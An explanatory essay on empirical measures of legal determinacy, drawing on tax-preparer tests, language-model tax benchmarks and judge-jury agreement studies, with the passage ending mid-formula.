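# How Determinate Legal Outcomes Are: The Empirical Evidence

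## What it means for law to settle an outcome, and how that is measured

Legal indeterminacy means that the law permits more than one result in a case. How common it is matters to anyone who must follow a legal text, such as a tax preparer, a police officer, a judge, or an AI system instructed to comply with a statute. "Follow the law" is a fairly complete instruction if the text nearly always permits only one answer. If it often permits several, whoever applies the text must also choose among them on grounds the text doesn't provide.

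Lawyers and philosophers have argued for about a century over how far the law settles outcomes, mostly through examples. A smaller group of researchers has tried to measure it. They give the same case file to several judges, compare the decisions of judges who are randomly assigned cases, or test how often outsiders can predict rulings. None of these methods directly measures the share of cases that the law leaves open.

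### Determinacy, disagreement, error and predictability

A legal question is *determinate* if the law requires exactly one result, and *indeterminate* if it permits more than one. Leiter (2010), in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, describes the formalist view of judging as holding that the legitimate legal reasons open to a judge justify "one and only one outcome". Even when a question is indeterminate, the law can still rule out some results. A statute that allows a prison term of two to five years permits a sentence of three years or four, but not ten.

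Whether a question is determinate depends partly on what counts as law. Fischman points out in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* that a theory which admits moral principles as sources of law may determine a unique outcome more often than one which admits only legal texts. Social scientists who study judges mostly take the narrower view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*. They count statutes, earlier rulings and the like as law, and treat a judge's political commitments as a rival influence. A natural lawyer could object that some moral and political considerations are themselves legally binding. The encyclopedia's reply is that no existing theory treats a commitment to the Republican Party platform as a legal norm. That seems right, but it is less obvious that a judge's view of what fairness requires can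 be excluded in the same way.

The *disagreement rate* is the probability that two deciders, each deciding alone, would reach different results in the same case. Fischman, who calls it "inconsistency", defines it by an ideal experiment in which the parties litigate the case twice, in exactly the same way, before two judges who decide in complete isolation. An *error* is a decision that conflicts with the result the law requires, so error is possible only where the law is determinate. Even a court of last resort can err in this sense. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compares such a court to the official scorer of a game. Nobody can overturn the scorer's ruling, but the scorer can still misapply the scoring rule. *Predictability* is how reliably someone can forecast the result before the decision.

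Equal grant rates don't determine how often two judges would disagree. In Fischman's example, two judges would each grant half of the same hundred applications. If they would grant the same fifty, they never disagree. If they would grant opposite fifties, they always disagree, and if both toss coins, they disagree about half the time. He adds that even the true disagreement rate would not show whether the decisions were correct, since two judges who always agree may be right in every case or wrong in every case. Disagreement can also rise as errors fall. Suppose a court's two judges decide every case identically and wrongly, and a third judge joins who decides every case correctly. If the three share the work equally, the error rate falls from 100 per cent to two thirds, while the disagreement rate, averaged over the pairs of judges, rises from zero to two thirds.

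Predictability also comes apart from determinacy. Many of the American legal realists, a movement of the 1920s and 1930s, thought legal rules largely indeterminate and court decisions regular enough to forecast all the same. There is nothing paradoxical in this. Judges with the same schooling and outlook may agree on questions that the statute leaves wide open. In the other direction, a filing deadline can be perfectly determinate while a careless registry applies it erratically. So agreement is not proof that the law settled the matter. Nor does disagreement prove that the law left it open, because one of the two judges may simply have made a mistake. (Fischman plots the combinations of indeterminacy and error that a given set of decision rates allows.)

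### Three positions on how much the law settles

Hart held that the law is clear in most cases. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a motor car, but whether it covers roller skates is open, and whoever settles that question must choose. Hart thought such open questions unavoidable, because general words do not clearly apply or fail to apply in every case, and legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts or know in advance what they would want in each. But most of legal life, he wrote, runs on "determinate rules" that people apply to themselves without asking an official. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that even the hard cases were open. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) returned to his earlier claim that they, too, have right answers. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, explains that Dworkin took legal arguments to be arguments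 of political morality, so the claim depends on there being right answers to most questions of value. The sceptics hold that rules seldom decide cases. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The New Legal Realism*, start from the realist Karl Llewellyn, who wrote in 1931 that in any case "doubtful enough to make litigation respectable" a judge has at least two authoritative premises available, and they contradict each other.

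Data on judicial disagreement can test some of these positions better than others. For Dworkin, the rate of indeterminacy is zero by definition, so all disagreement among judges is error. Some sceptics instead set the rate of error at zero. If law is only a prophecy of what courts will do, as Oliver Wendell Holmes put it in 1897, a court cannot get the law wrong, and every disagreement marks a point that was open. Hart's position is the easiest to test, because it implies that judges agree widely in ordinary cases and disagree more at the margins. Yet wide agreement would not by itself refute a sceptic, who could answer, as Hart's chapter explains, that judges may behave regularly enough for everyone else to plan around them without treating any rule as binding on themselves.

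### Three research designs

The most direct design is to give the same case to several deciders. For example, a researcher sends a written file to fifty judges, or asks a judge to note a private verdict while the jury is out. Because the answers concern the same case, the researcher can count disagreements instead of inferring them. The weakness is a lack of realism. Fischman lists the standard complaints about written surveys: the judges hear no advocates, write no opinion and affect no actual person, and some may refuse to take part if they fear that the results will be used to support a reform they oppose. He has a higher opinion of sentencing councils, in which judges independently recommend a sentence for a real offender before they discuss it. Votes on appeal panels, where three or more judges decide a real case, are not independent, because the judges deliberate and often defer to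 one another. The choice of cases also matters, since a researcher who picks interesting files will find more disagreement than one who draws files at random from a registry.

A different design leaves the work of the courts alone and relies on *random assignment*. Many courts distribute cases among judges by lot. Over a few hundred cases each judge should then receive a comparable pile, and if one grants far more than another, the difference must lie in the judges. Miles and Sunstein call this "a sort of natural experiment", and its great merit is that the cases and the stakes are real. But nobody ever sees the same case decided twice. All that the researcher has is each judge's rate, and rates only confine the disagreement rate to a range. If two judges grant shares *p* and *q* of their cases, Fischman shows, then

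disagreement is at least |*p* − *q*| and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

The minimum holds when the more generous judge grants every case the stricter one would. The maximum holds when the cases they grant overlap as little as their grant rates allow.

For the two judges who each grant half, the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent, so we can't tell from their grant rates how often they disagree. Fischman tests the formula on two US Supreme Court justices, whose actual rate of disagreement is known because all the justices vote on the same cases. Between 2000 and 2009 Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 per cent of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62 per cent. Those rates alone put their disagreement anywhere from 33 to 91 per cent; the actual figure was 41. The minimum was the better guide here, though Fischman warns against assuming that it always will be. Disagreement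 will be close to the minimum when judges differ along a single scale, say from strict to lenient in one type of case, but a docket that mixes many kinds of dispute can push it higher.

The design also requires that the set of cases not depend on the judge. A study limited to published opinions violates this requirement if some judges publish more readily than others. Both designs usually treat each judge as consistent over time, although the same judge might decide the same file differently a month later.

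In the third design, someone forecasts the result before the court decides, and the researcher scores the forecasts. Llewellyn hoped in 1931 that large counts of reported cases would make prediction more certain, and remarked that he knew of no published results. A forecasting study measures predictability directly, but it is weaker evidence about determinacy, because a forecaster may succeed by knowing the judges' politics or the kind of litigant who tends to win, without consulting the law. A forecast may fail because the law did not settle the outcome, because the judge erred, or because the forecaster misunderstood the law.

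### Agreement by luck, and the base rate

A raw agreement figure can flatter the deciders. Take two examiners who each grant 10 and refuse 90 of the same 100 benefit claims, and who reach the same result in 86 of them. That sounds like a well-regulated office. But two examiners who refused 90 per cent of claims at random would agree on 82 of the 100 by luck, since both would refuse 81 and both would grant 1. *Chance-corrected agreement*, or *kappa*, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the deciders fill:

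κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate that luck would produce, given how often each decider reaches each result. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would yield. For the two examiners it is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. The files show what the low figure is picking up: of the ten claims that each examiner granted, they had only three in common.

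Kappa can discount agreement that the law produced, because it attributes to chance whatever agreement the deciders' overall rates would predict, and the law may be the reason for those rates. If a hundred motorists contest parking fines, all the fines are plainly valid, and two adjudicators uphold every one, then observed and chance agreement both equal 1. The formula gives zero divided by zero, so kappa is undefined even though the law settled every case. Kappa is therefore best read alongside the raw agreement rate.

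The *base rate* is the baseline for judging forecasts, as chance agreement is for judging agreement between deciders. It is how often the most common outcome occurs, which is also the score of a forecaster who always predicts that outcome. If an appeal court reverses in 70 of 100 cases, someone who always predicts "reverse" is right 70 per cent of the time without reading any of the cases. A forecaster who scores 75 per cent has improved on that by five percentage points out of a possible thirty. The comparison is fairest when the base rate comes from earlier years, because forecasters can't know this year's rate until the year is over.

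### Which disputes reach a court

These methods usually start from cases brought to an official, which are a small and unrepresentative part of the conduct that law governs. Drivers stop at red lights, employers pay the minimum wage, and home buyers register their title, all without a case arising. Of the disputes that arise, people drop some and settle others. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990) applies the usual image, a pyramid with appeals at the top, to employment discrimination. *Selection of disputes* is the process by which people obey the law, settle or never bring a case when the outcome is clear, so that courts see an unusually contestable remainder.

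Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) gave the standard account of how settlement does this. Their model places accident cases on a line, ordered by how careless the defendant was, with the legal standard as a point on it. The plaintiff wins every case in which the defendant was more careless than the standard allows and loses the rest. Each party estimates where its own case lies, with some random error. They go to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than (*C* − *S*)/*J*, where *C* is the two sides' joint cost of a trial, *S* their joint cost of settling, and *J* the damages. If a trial would cost the parties 20,000 dollars more than a settlement and the damages are 100,000 dollars, the plaintiff's estimate must be more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's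 for the case to go to trial.

Klerman and Lee give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case falls exactly on the legal standard, and the defendant thinks it falls one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff then sees a 50 per cent chance of winning, while the defendant puts that chance at 16 per cent, and with a gap of 34 points they litigate. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the same disagreement about the facts would produce a gap of only about two points, and they would settle. Close cases therefore go to trial more often than clear ones, even though every case in this model has a correct answer. The law can be fully determinate even when most trials are close calls, as long as the parties cannot tell which side of the standard their case falls on.

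Later models disagree about the direction of selection. Where the defendant knows more than the plaintiff, defendants who expect to lose settle, so those who go to trial tend to have good defences, whether or not their cases are close. The evidence is also mixed. Klerman and Lee rate a study of medical malpractice files by David Studdert and Michelle Mello as perhaps the best test. Expert reviewers assessed both settled and litigated claims, and claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for claims that did not. Thirteenth-century private prosecutions showed the opposite pattern. For a time judges took jury verdicts even where the parties had settled, and Klerman found that juries gave guilty verdicts in 82 per cent of the litigated cases and 37 per cent of the settled ones. In *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*,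 Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) found that settlements in New York closely resembled court awards, in average and in spread, which may mean that selection there was small or absent. They also showed that versions of the usual models could produce the same pattern.

So litigated cases are very probably not a random sample, and how contestable they are will vary by field. Selection can also distort the disagreement rate. Fischman observes that judges who would rank all possible disputes from weak to strong in much the same order might show no common order among the disputes that are not settled. Their disagreement could then be as high as their grant rates permit.

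Counting only litigated cases can overstate how often judges would disagree about a rule. Suppose a rule governs 10,000 transactions, 100 of them reach court, and judges would disagree about 30 of those. The disagreement rate is 30 per cent among litigated cases but 0.3 per cent among all transactions, assuming the judges would agree on the other 9,900. A lack of litigation is weak evidence for that assumption, since some people with a sound claim never sue because a lawsuit costs too much, and some comply with a doubtful reading of a rule out of caution. Still, Hart and the sceptics may have been describing different sets of cases. Llewellyn's remark was about cases worth litigating, and Leiter (2024), in *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis*, limits the realists' argument mostly to appeals, whereas Hart was writing about the rules that people follow every day. A high disagreement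 rate among appeal judges is consistent with both accounts.

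## One family's finances given to fifty tax preparers

From 1988 the American magazine *Money* ran a series of tests in which it sent the finances of one invented family to about fifty professional tax preparers and compared their returns. In test after test, no two preparers arrived at the same tax. We would expect the law to determine outcomes well in income tax, because its rules are detailed, most of them produce a number, and tens of millions of people apply them every year without asking a judge.

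### The *Money* tests

For the first test, the magazine recruited sixty preparers: fifteen accountants from national firms, fifteen from local or regional firms, fifteen preparers from the storefront chain H&R Block, and fifteen enrolled agents, who qualify by working for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) or passing its examination. Fifty completed the return. The Johnsons, an invented couple, earned $100,000 between them, had three children with taxable incomes, moved during the year and rented out a second home for part of it. Preparers could telephone the magazine for more facts. Anrig's *Even Seasoned Pros Are Confused This Year* reported tax totals from $7,202 to $11,881, with an average of $9,105. The magazine set no correct figure because the law was imprecise on several points that the family's finances raised.

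Later tests did have a target. It was $12,038 for the 1990 test, according to Topolnicki's *The Pros Flub Our Third Annual Tax-Return Test*, and $26,619 for the 1992 test, according to Money's *5th Annual Tax Return Test Tax Payers, Start Worrying!* In both years the magazine asked accountants who had done well in the previous test to write the new one and work out the answer. For the seventh test, reported in early 1997, Money's tax editor, a former IRS audit manager, set the target at $42,336. The answer key was therefore always one expert's return, though a second expert reviewed it in 1992 and 1997.

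| Year of article | Preparers | Lowest tax | Highest tax | Returns free of significant error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 50 | $7,202 | $11,881 | no target set |
| 1989 | 50 | $12,539 | $35,813 | 10 |
| 1990 | 50 | $9,806 | $21,216 | 2 |
| 1992 | 48 | $16,219 | $46,564 | 0 |
| 1997 | 45 | $36,322 | $94,438 | none matched the target |

The magazine's articles date these results differently. The 1992 article lists ten error-free returns for 1988, two for 1989 and one for 1990, whereas Topolnicki places the ten in the 1989 test and the two in the 1990 test. The 1992 article seems to go by tax year, which would place the single error-free return in the 1991 test.

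The contests do not measure how often preparers disagree about an ordinary return, because the participants were volunteers and the accountants who invented the families made their finances difficult. The Johnsons, for example, fell under the alternative minimum tax, which affected fewer than 1 per cent of returns and is a parallel calculation that stops people with large deductions from paying very little. But the designer of the 1990 test thought that a professional would see each of its problems once or twice a season. The contests were also more realistic than most laboratory studies. Ashton (2000), in *Accuracy, agreement, and aggressiveness in tax reporting*, notes that laboratory experiments tend to keep preparers from consulting colleagues or using their usual aids, and to give them little financial or reputational reason to do well.

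### Mistakes, open questions and caution

Ashton analysed the six contests from 1988 to 1993 for the three qualities in the paper's title, and the statistically significant results often conflicted with laboratory findings. Preparers may disagree because some make mistakes, because the tax code is ambiguous, or because some claim every deduction they can defend while others avoid anything the IRS might challenge.

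Anrig's account of the 1988 returns includes examples of error, unsettled law and willingness to take risks. Thirteen preparers made what the magazine called blunders, and twenty mistakenly counted $400 of mutual fund fees as income, unaware that Congress had changed the rule the previous December. The law on the interest deduction was unsettled because the IRS had not yet written final regulations on a second mortgage on a second home that the owner rents out for part of the year. The fifty preparers produced 49 different figures for that deduction, from $17,320 to $21,022. Willingness to take risks shows most clearly in the treatment of a $200 payment for a four-year magazine subscription. Thirty-eight preparers followed IRS regulations and deducted a quarter of it. The other twelve deducted all of it because no law forbade this, although an auditor would probably have disallowed the extra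 $150.

It can be hard to tell which of these has happened, as an item from the 1990 test shows. The invented Smiths moved from Phoenix to Los Angeles and rented out their old house at a loss for some months until they could sell it. The IRS and the US Tax Court had both held that renting out your home for a few months while it is for sale does not turn it into a rental property, so you can deduct expenses only up to the amount of the rent and cannot claim a loss. But in 1985 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers Arizona and California, had allowed the loss in a similar case. The model return claimed a loss of $5,440, and most preparers did the same. Six did not, which added $1,523 to the family's tax. The magazine penalised neither answer.

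If the appeals court's ruling governed the Smiths, as Topolnicki says it did, they were entitled to the loss, and the six preparers who omitted it misapplied the law. If the earlier case was similar but distinguishable, the question was still open. The six may also have thought the loss lawful but decided that $1,523 was not worth an argument with the IRS, in which case they did not disagree with their colleagues about the law. The first explanation seems strongest as a matter of law, but we can't tell from six identical omissions what the preparers were thinking. By contrast, one accountant made an indefensible error by claiming a child-care credit on $8,000 of expenses when the form stated a limit of $4,800, which produced a credit of $1,600 instead of $960.

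Some of the spread came from choices that the law expressly allows. The Smiths had sold 1,000 of their 3,500 shares in a mutual fund without specifying which ones, and the rules let preparers choose among three ways of calculating what those shares had cost. One method gave a loss of $1,800, while one preparer reported a gain of $12,000, a difference of $3,864 in tax. The rule is clear, but it left the tax due indeterminate. The tax becomes determinate only if preparers must find the lowest lawful amount, which is how the 1992 article defined its target. That is a reasonable requirement for preparers working for a client, but it isn't in the tax code.

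The two error-free returns of 1990 came to $11,968 and $11,861, within $177 of the target, while the full range was $11,410. That doesn't mean mistakes caused nearly all of the spread, because a preparer could have left out the rental loss, or chosen a costlier method for the shares, and landed well above the target without breaking a rule. Mistakes probably do account for the extremes. The highest total in 1992 was almost $20,000 over the target, and $14,400 of that came from a single wrong figure in the alternative minimum tax.

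The 1992 winner, William Fritz, shows why distance from the model return's total is a poor measure of error. He computed a tax of $26,878, which was $259 more than the model return. He had made three mistakes that together lowered the tax by $214, and a series of cautious but justified decisions that raised it by $473. One of those decisions concerned a home office that took up a tenth of the house's floor area but was one of its seven rooms. Fritz deducted 10 per cent of the household's expenses, compared with 14.28 per cent in the model return, and the magazine accepted both.

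### Undercover visits

In early 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, tested tax preparers using much simpler finances than the family's, with a correct answer already in mind. Its staff posed as taxpayers at 19 branches of commercial tax chains in one metropolitan area. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2006) called this a limited study. Only 2 of the 19 returns showed the correct refund, and both still contained mistakes, according to testimony quoted in Don't Mess With Taxes' *Problems with paid preparers* (2006). The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that preparers left income from a side job off 10 returns, and that only 2 of the 9 returns for an invented plumber reported itemised deductions correctly.

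Those omissions have nothing to do with ambiguity. The same is probably true of most of the failures in an earlier covert test, in which auditors from the Treasury's inspector general asked IRS employees at walk-in assistance centres to prepare returns. *Thumbs Down* (Physician's Money Digest, 2004) reports that 83 per cent of the returns were incorrect.

*Money*'s telephone tests of the IRS support the same conclusion. Each year the magazine put ten questions to a hundred IRS staff, ten people to a question. The staff gave wrong answers 45 per cent of the time in 1988, 41 per cent in 1989 and 28 per cent in 1990, after the agency had reformed its training. Different accountants helped to write the questions, so the years aren't strictly comparable. But the drop suggests that some of the errors were mistakes that better training could prevent, rather than the result of gaps in the tax code.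 In 1990 most staff did well when they could look up the answer in a basic IRS booklet, and worse when the answer was harder to find.

### How small disagreements compound

A tax return combines many decisions into one number, and two preparers reach the same number only if they agree on nearly all of them. Suppose a return requires thirty independent decisions and two preparers agree on each with probability *a*. They agree on all thirty with probability *a*³⁰, which is 74 per cent if *a* is 99 per cent, 21 per cent if *a* is 95 per cent, and 4 per cent if *a* is 90 per cent.

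The 1988 test gives real figures to work with. On the property tax for the second home, 44 preparers followed an appeals court's formula and 6 followed the stricter one of the IRS. The probability that two preparers picked at random agree on that item is

(44 × 43 + 6 × 5) / (50 × 49) = 0.78.

For the magazine subscription, where preparers split 38 to 12, the same calculation gives a 0.63 probability that two preparers agree. Each question had a clear majority answer, but if the choices are independent, two preparers agree on both only 49 per cent of the time. Including two recent changes in the law, one missed by 20 preparers and the other by 21, lowers this to about 13 per cent, if everyone else handled those items alike.

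The fifty preparers gave 49 different answers for the interest deduction, so only one of the 1,225 possible pairs agreed. This item alone made fifty different totals almost inevitable, even if nobody had made a mistake elsewhere.

The famous result is less damning than it sounds, because an exact match is a very strict test. Thirty-four of the fifty totals were within $500 of the average. Assuming that judgments are independent also exaggerates how much disagreements compound, since a preparer who is cautious about one deduction is likely to be cautious about the next, and colleagues talk to each other. In 1988, five enrolled agents came within $9 of one another, and one of them said that several of the group had discussed the harder points.

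Disagreement also spreads through a return, because the way one item is classified changes the effect of others. In the 1992 test, the fictional Butler family had refinanced their house and spent part of the new loan on equipment for the wife's business. Seventeen preparers allocated some of the interest to the business purchases, and 26 did not. The family was subject to the alternative minimum tax, which disallows part of the itemised deduction for interest but does not affect business expenses. The same interest payment therefore produced a different tax depending on which schedule it appeared on.

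Most court decisions don't reveal their intermediate steps in this way. Two judges can disagree about several points in a case and still both find for the claimant, and a study that compares only outcomes will count them as agreeing. If agreement required the same award to the dollar, judges would presumably disagree more often, as the tax preparers did.

### Language models preparing whole returns

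Since 2025 researchers have given language models the same kind of task, usually with the facts already sorted into the right boxes. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 51 invented and fairly simple federal returns, four times each. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 81 per cent of individual lines right, but it got every evaluated line right in 32 per cent of attempts. The models also gave inconsistent answers when given the same return again. Some of the mistakes were tiny. Claude Opus 4 computed a tax of $2,789 on an income of $26,000 by applying the percentage for each bracket, but the IRS instructions require anyone with a taxable income below $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792. The law is determinate here to the dollar, so the model's answer was wrong. If errors of up to $5 a line are allowed, Gemini's score rises from 32 to 52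 per cent.

Newer models do better but are still unreliable. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) found in *Law And Order* that GPT-6, working directly from the facts and the instructions for tax year 2025, completed 38 per cent of returns without a mistake, and 66 per cent when it could search the web. Without search, it got 83.2 per cent of the cells right. If its mistakes were independent, a return would have to contain only about five cells for 38 per cent of returns to be fully correct, and real returns have far more. The mistakes must therefore cluster in particular returns, which fits Bock and colleagues' observation that one mistake often carries through the lines below it.

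The same model scored 100 per cent when it translated the tax forms into a computer program, corrected the program against practice returns with known answers, and then ran it on returns it had not seen. (The paper reports testing 51 returns, but its 2025 percentages fit a set of 50 for direct answers and 40 for programs, so the comparison may not be exact.) In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a hand-written program for the 2018 income tax matched an independent calculator to within a dollar on all 200 invented returns. The calculation seems to be determinate once someone has classified the facts.

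*TaxLab*, a 2026 benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, has 55 invented cases in which an agent must ask a simulated taxpayer for any missing facts. Claude Opus 5.5 completed every key field correctly in 64.0 per cent of cases, the highest rate among nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on the final result of the return, at 81.8 per cent. The stronger models' remaining errors were concentrated in a few areas. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was about five times its average.

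These scores can't show how often the tax code leaves a question open, because each benchmark compares the model with a single answer key. Bock and colleagues acknowledge that rounding rules occasionally permit more than one strictly correct value. The key can also be wrong. Han and colleagues compared 50 cells of a program written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference version and found that seven behaved differently. Six of those were the model's mistakes. In the seventh, the reference program gave widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 where the instructions specified $200,000.

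## Judges and juries deciding the same trials

Criminal trials have no known correct verdict to check a jury's decision against, but that decision can be compared with the judge's view. The judge hears the same witnesses and would have decided the case if there had been no jury. In the 1950s the Chicago Jury Project, a research programme at the University of Chicago, asked judges what verdict they would have given.

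### The Chicago Jury Project

According to *Jury Decision Making*, the taping of several real deliberations in a federal court caused a public outcry in 1955, and the federal government and most states banned access to the jury room. The project's experiments used mock juries instead. Its survey of trial judges did not need access because it asked only for the judge's own opinion.

*The American Jury* (Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, 1966) reports the results from 3,576 criminal trials before 555 judges, held in 1954, 1955 and 1958 in 47 states and the District of Columbia. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) reprints the main table, which splits trials with a hung jury evenly between convictions and acquittals.

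| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge would acquit | 14% | 3% |
| Judge would convict | 19% | 64% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of criminal trials. When they disagreed, the jury was more lenient about six times out of seven. The agreement rate in civil trials was also 78 per cent, but *Jury Research in America* notes that when judge and jury disagreed in those trials, juries did not tend to favour either side more than judges did. Kalven and Zeisel planned a companion volume on civil juries, but it never appeared.

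### What 78 per cent agreement is worth

The judges would have convicted in 83 per cent of these trials, and the juries convicted in 67 per cent. They agreed in 78 per cent of trials, but if both had convicted at those rates without regard to the evidence, they would still have agreed in about 61 per cent. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore 0.43. Juries that convicted every defendant would have agreed with the judge in 83 per cent of trials, five points more than the real juries did.

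Judges agreed with juries more often on convictions than on acquittals. The judge would have convicted in 64 of the 67 cases where the jury convicted, but agreed with only 14 of the 33 acquittals and would have convicted in the other 19.

Kappa probably corrects too much for chance here, though. Prosecutors tend not to take weak cases to trial, so judges and juries may both convict often because the evidence is usually strong. The same raw figure would mean more in a civil court if judges and juries each found for the plaintiff about half the time, because chance agreement would then be 50 per cent and kappa 0.56.

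Comparing only verdicts of guilty or not guilty hides some disagreement, because judge and jury may both convict but on different charges. When Kalven and Zeisel also counted differences over the charge and trials in which the jury could not reach a verdict, they found disagreement in 1,063 trials, or 30 per cent. That figure does not include differences over the sentence.

### Later studies

Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, studied 75 civil and 85 criminal trials before 103 judges, as part of an experiment on whether taking notes and questioning witnesses helps jurors. According to the encyclopedia article *Jury*, judge and jury agreed in 74 per cent of the criminal trials, and in 23 per cent only the judge would have convicted. In Arizona, Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman (2000), in *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial*, randomly assigned civil juries either to discuss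 the evidence during the trial or to wait until the end, as juries traditionally must. Judges agreed with 77 per cent of the verdicts overall, and the discussions did not change that rate.

The fullest replication of Kalven and Zeisel's study came from the National Center for State Courts, which was studying hung juries. In 2000 and 2001 court staff at four sites gave questionnaires to the judge, the lawyers and the jurors in felony trials. Eisenberg and colleagues used the 318 trials with both a judge's verdict and a jury outcome. Judge and jury agreed in 75 per cent of these trials. Only the judge would have convicted in 19 per cent, and only the jury convicted in 6 per cent. The agreement rate did not differ significantly from Kalven and Zeisel's, although juries had since become more representative of the population and the Supreme Court had extended defendants' right to a lawyer.

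The sites differ greatly, which the average does not show. The table leaves out hung juries, and the kappas are calculated from the counts that Eisenberg and colleagues give for each site.

| Site | Trials | Agreement | Only judge convicts | Only jury convicts | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maricopa County (Phoenix) | 79 | 89% | 3 trials | 6 trials | 0.68 |
| Los Angeles | 67 | 88% | 7 trials | 1 trial | 0.57 |
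| Bronx | 68 | 66% | 16 trials | 7 trials | 0.21 |
| Washington, DC | 76 | 64% | 25 trials | 2 trials | 0.19 |

All four courts required proof beyond reasonable doubt, yet in Washington judge and jury agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance. The mix of cases may explain part of the difference between courts. If Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, for example, prosecutors and defendants there will strike different plea bargains, and different cases will reach trial. The samples are also small. Still, a national agreement rate of 75 or 78 per cent shouldn't be assumed to hold in every court.

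### Close evidence and legal difficulty

One of Kalven and Zeisel's questionnaires asked the judge whether the defendant's guilt or innocence was very clear or a close question. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, cites a reanalysis of those answers by the statisticians Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair. Judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 clear cases, or 91 per cent, and in 307 of the 516 close ones, or 59 per cent. Hart's account predicts this pattern of wide agreement in plain cases and much less at the margin. But judges called 43 per cent of these trials close, a large share, as one would expect if the clearest cases end in a plea or a dropped charge.

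The later data are similar but messier. Judges rated how strongly the evidence favoured conviction on a seven-point scale. Judge and jury agreed in 86 per cent of the trials that the judge rated strong, 70 per cent of those rated medium and 81 per cent of the 26 rated weak. In the medium group the judge would have convicted 116 of 149 defendants, and the jury convicted 91. Juries seem to need a stronger case than judges do before they convict. That is surprising because, in a 1971 survey by Rita James Simon and Linda Mahan, judges translated "beyond reasonable doubt" into a probability of 89 per cent and jurors into 79 per cent. If people acted on those numbers, juries would convict more readily than judges.

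The difficulty of the law hardly affected how often judge and jury agreed. They agreed in 78 per cent of trials where the judge thought the law simple, 77 per cent where the judge thought it of medium complexity and 72 per cent where the judge thought it complex. The lower figure for complex law could easily be due to chance, since it comes from only 29 trials. Heuer and Penrod also found no significant relation between agreement and legal complexity, the complexity of the evidence or the quantity of information. These findings aren't quite evidence that the law was determinate, because a complicated statute may have only one correct application, while a simple phrase such as "reasonable force" may have several.

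### The reasons judges gave

Kalven and Zeisel also asked the judges why the jury had decided differently. According to the summary of their answers in *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010), differing views of the evidence accounted for 54 per cent of the disagreements, after weighting, and the jury's sentiments about the law or the defendant for 40 per cent. The other 6 per cent came from facts that only the judge knew and from one side having the better lawyer. *Jury* reports that facts and values both played a part in 45 per cent of disagreements, while 34 per cent were about facts alone and 21 per cent about values alone.

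Kalven and Zeisel developed from this the *liberation hypothesis*, which holds that jurors mostly follow the evidence, but when it is close they can give weight to sympathy, or to their dislike of a law, without feeling that they have defied the evidence. The US Supreme Court cited the book in 1968 when it held that states must offer a jury trial in serious criminal cases.

Farrell and Givelber object that all of these explanations came from judges and nobody asked the jurors. A judge who is sure a defendant was guilty may attribute an acquittal to sympathy when the jurors didn't believe a police officer. Kalven and Zeisel also mostly counted a case as close when the judge had named both evidence and values as reasons for the disagreement, so it is unsurprising that values mattered in close cases. Farrell and Givelber analysed the four-site data, which include jurors' own answers, and found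 that factors outside the law influenced judges as well as juries.

### Objections to the judges' verdicts

The sample from the 1950s depended partly on which trials the judges chose to report. Kalven and Zeisel suspected that some judges had left out trials with hung juries, and reviewers complained that the sample was unrepresentative. The survey could have exaggerated disagreement if judges were keener to report verdicts that had surprised them, or understated it if they forgot the awkward ones. This was less of a problem in the later study, because court staff distributed the questionnaires and judges returned 91 per cent of them. Its similar result is therefore reassuring, although judges gave no verdict of their own in 79 cases and two of the sites were chosen for their hung juries.

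Judges sometimes know things that the jury does not, such as evidence the judge has excluded, so the two are not deciding quite the same case. The judges attributed only 6 per cent of disagreements to this and unequal lawyers combined, or less than two trials in every hundred. They may have underestimated its effect, since it is hard to set aside a confession once you have read it.

The judge's verdict is also hypothetical, and nobody goes to prison because of it. A judge who already knows the jury's verdict may drift towards it. The four-site study dealt with this by asking for the judge's verdict before the jury returned, but that verdict was still hypothetical.

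### A ceiling on accuracy

Spencer, a statistician, used the agreement rate to estimate how often juries are right, without assuming that the judge is always right. If every case has one correct verdict, then whenever judge and jury disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree in 20 trials out of 100 and judges are on average at least as accurate as juries, the juries must have made at least 10 of those 20 mistakes, so their accuracy is at most 90 per cent.

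Judge and jury can also be wrong together. If both are right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the rate of agreement *A* is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which gives *p* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2.

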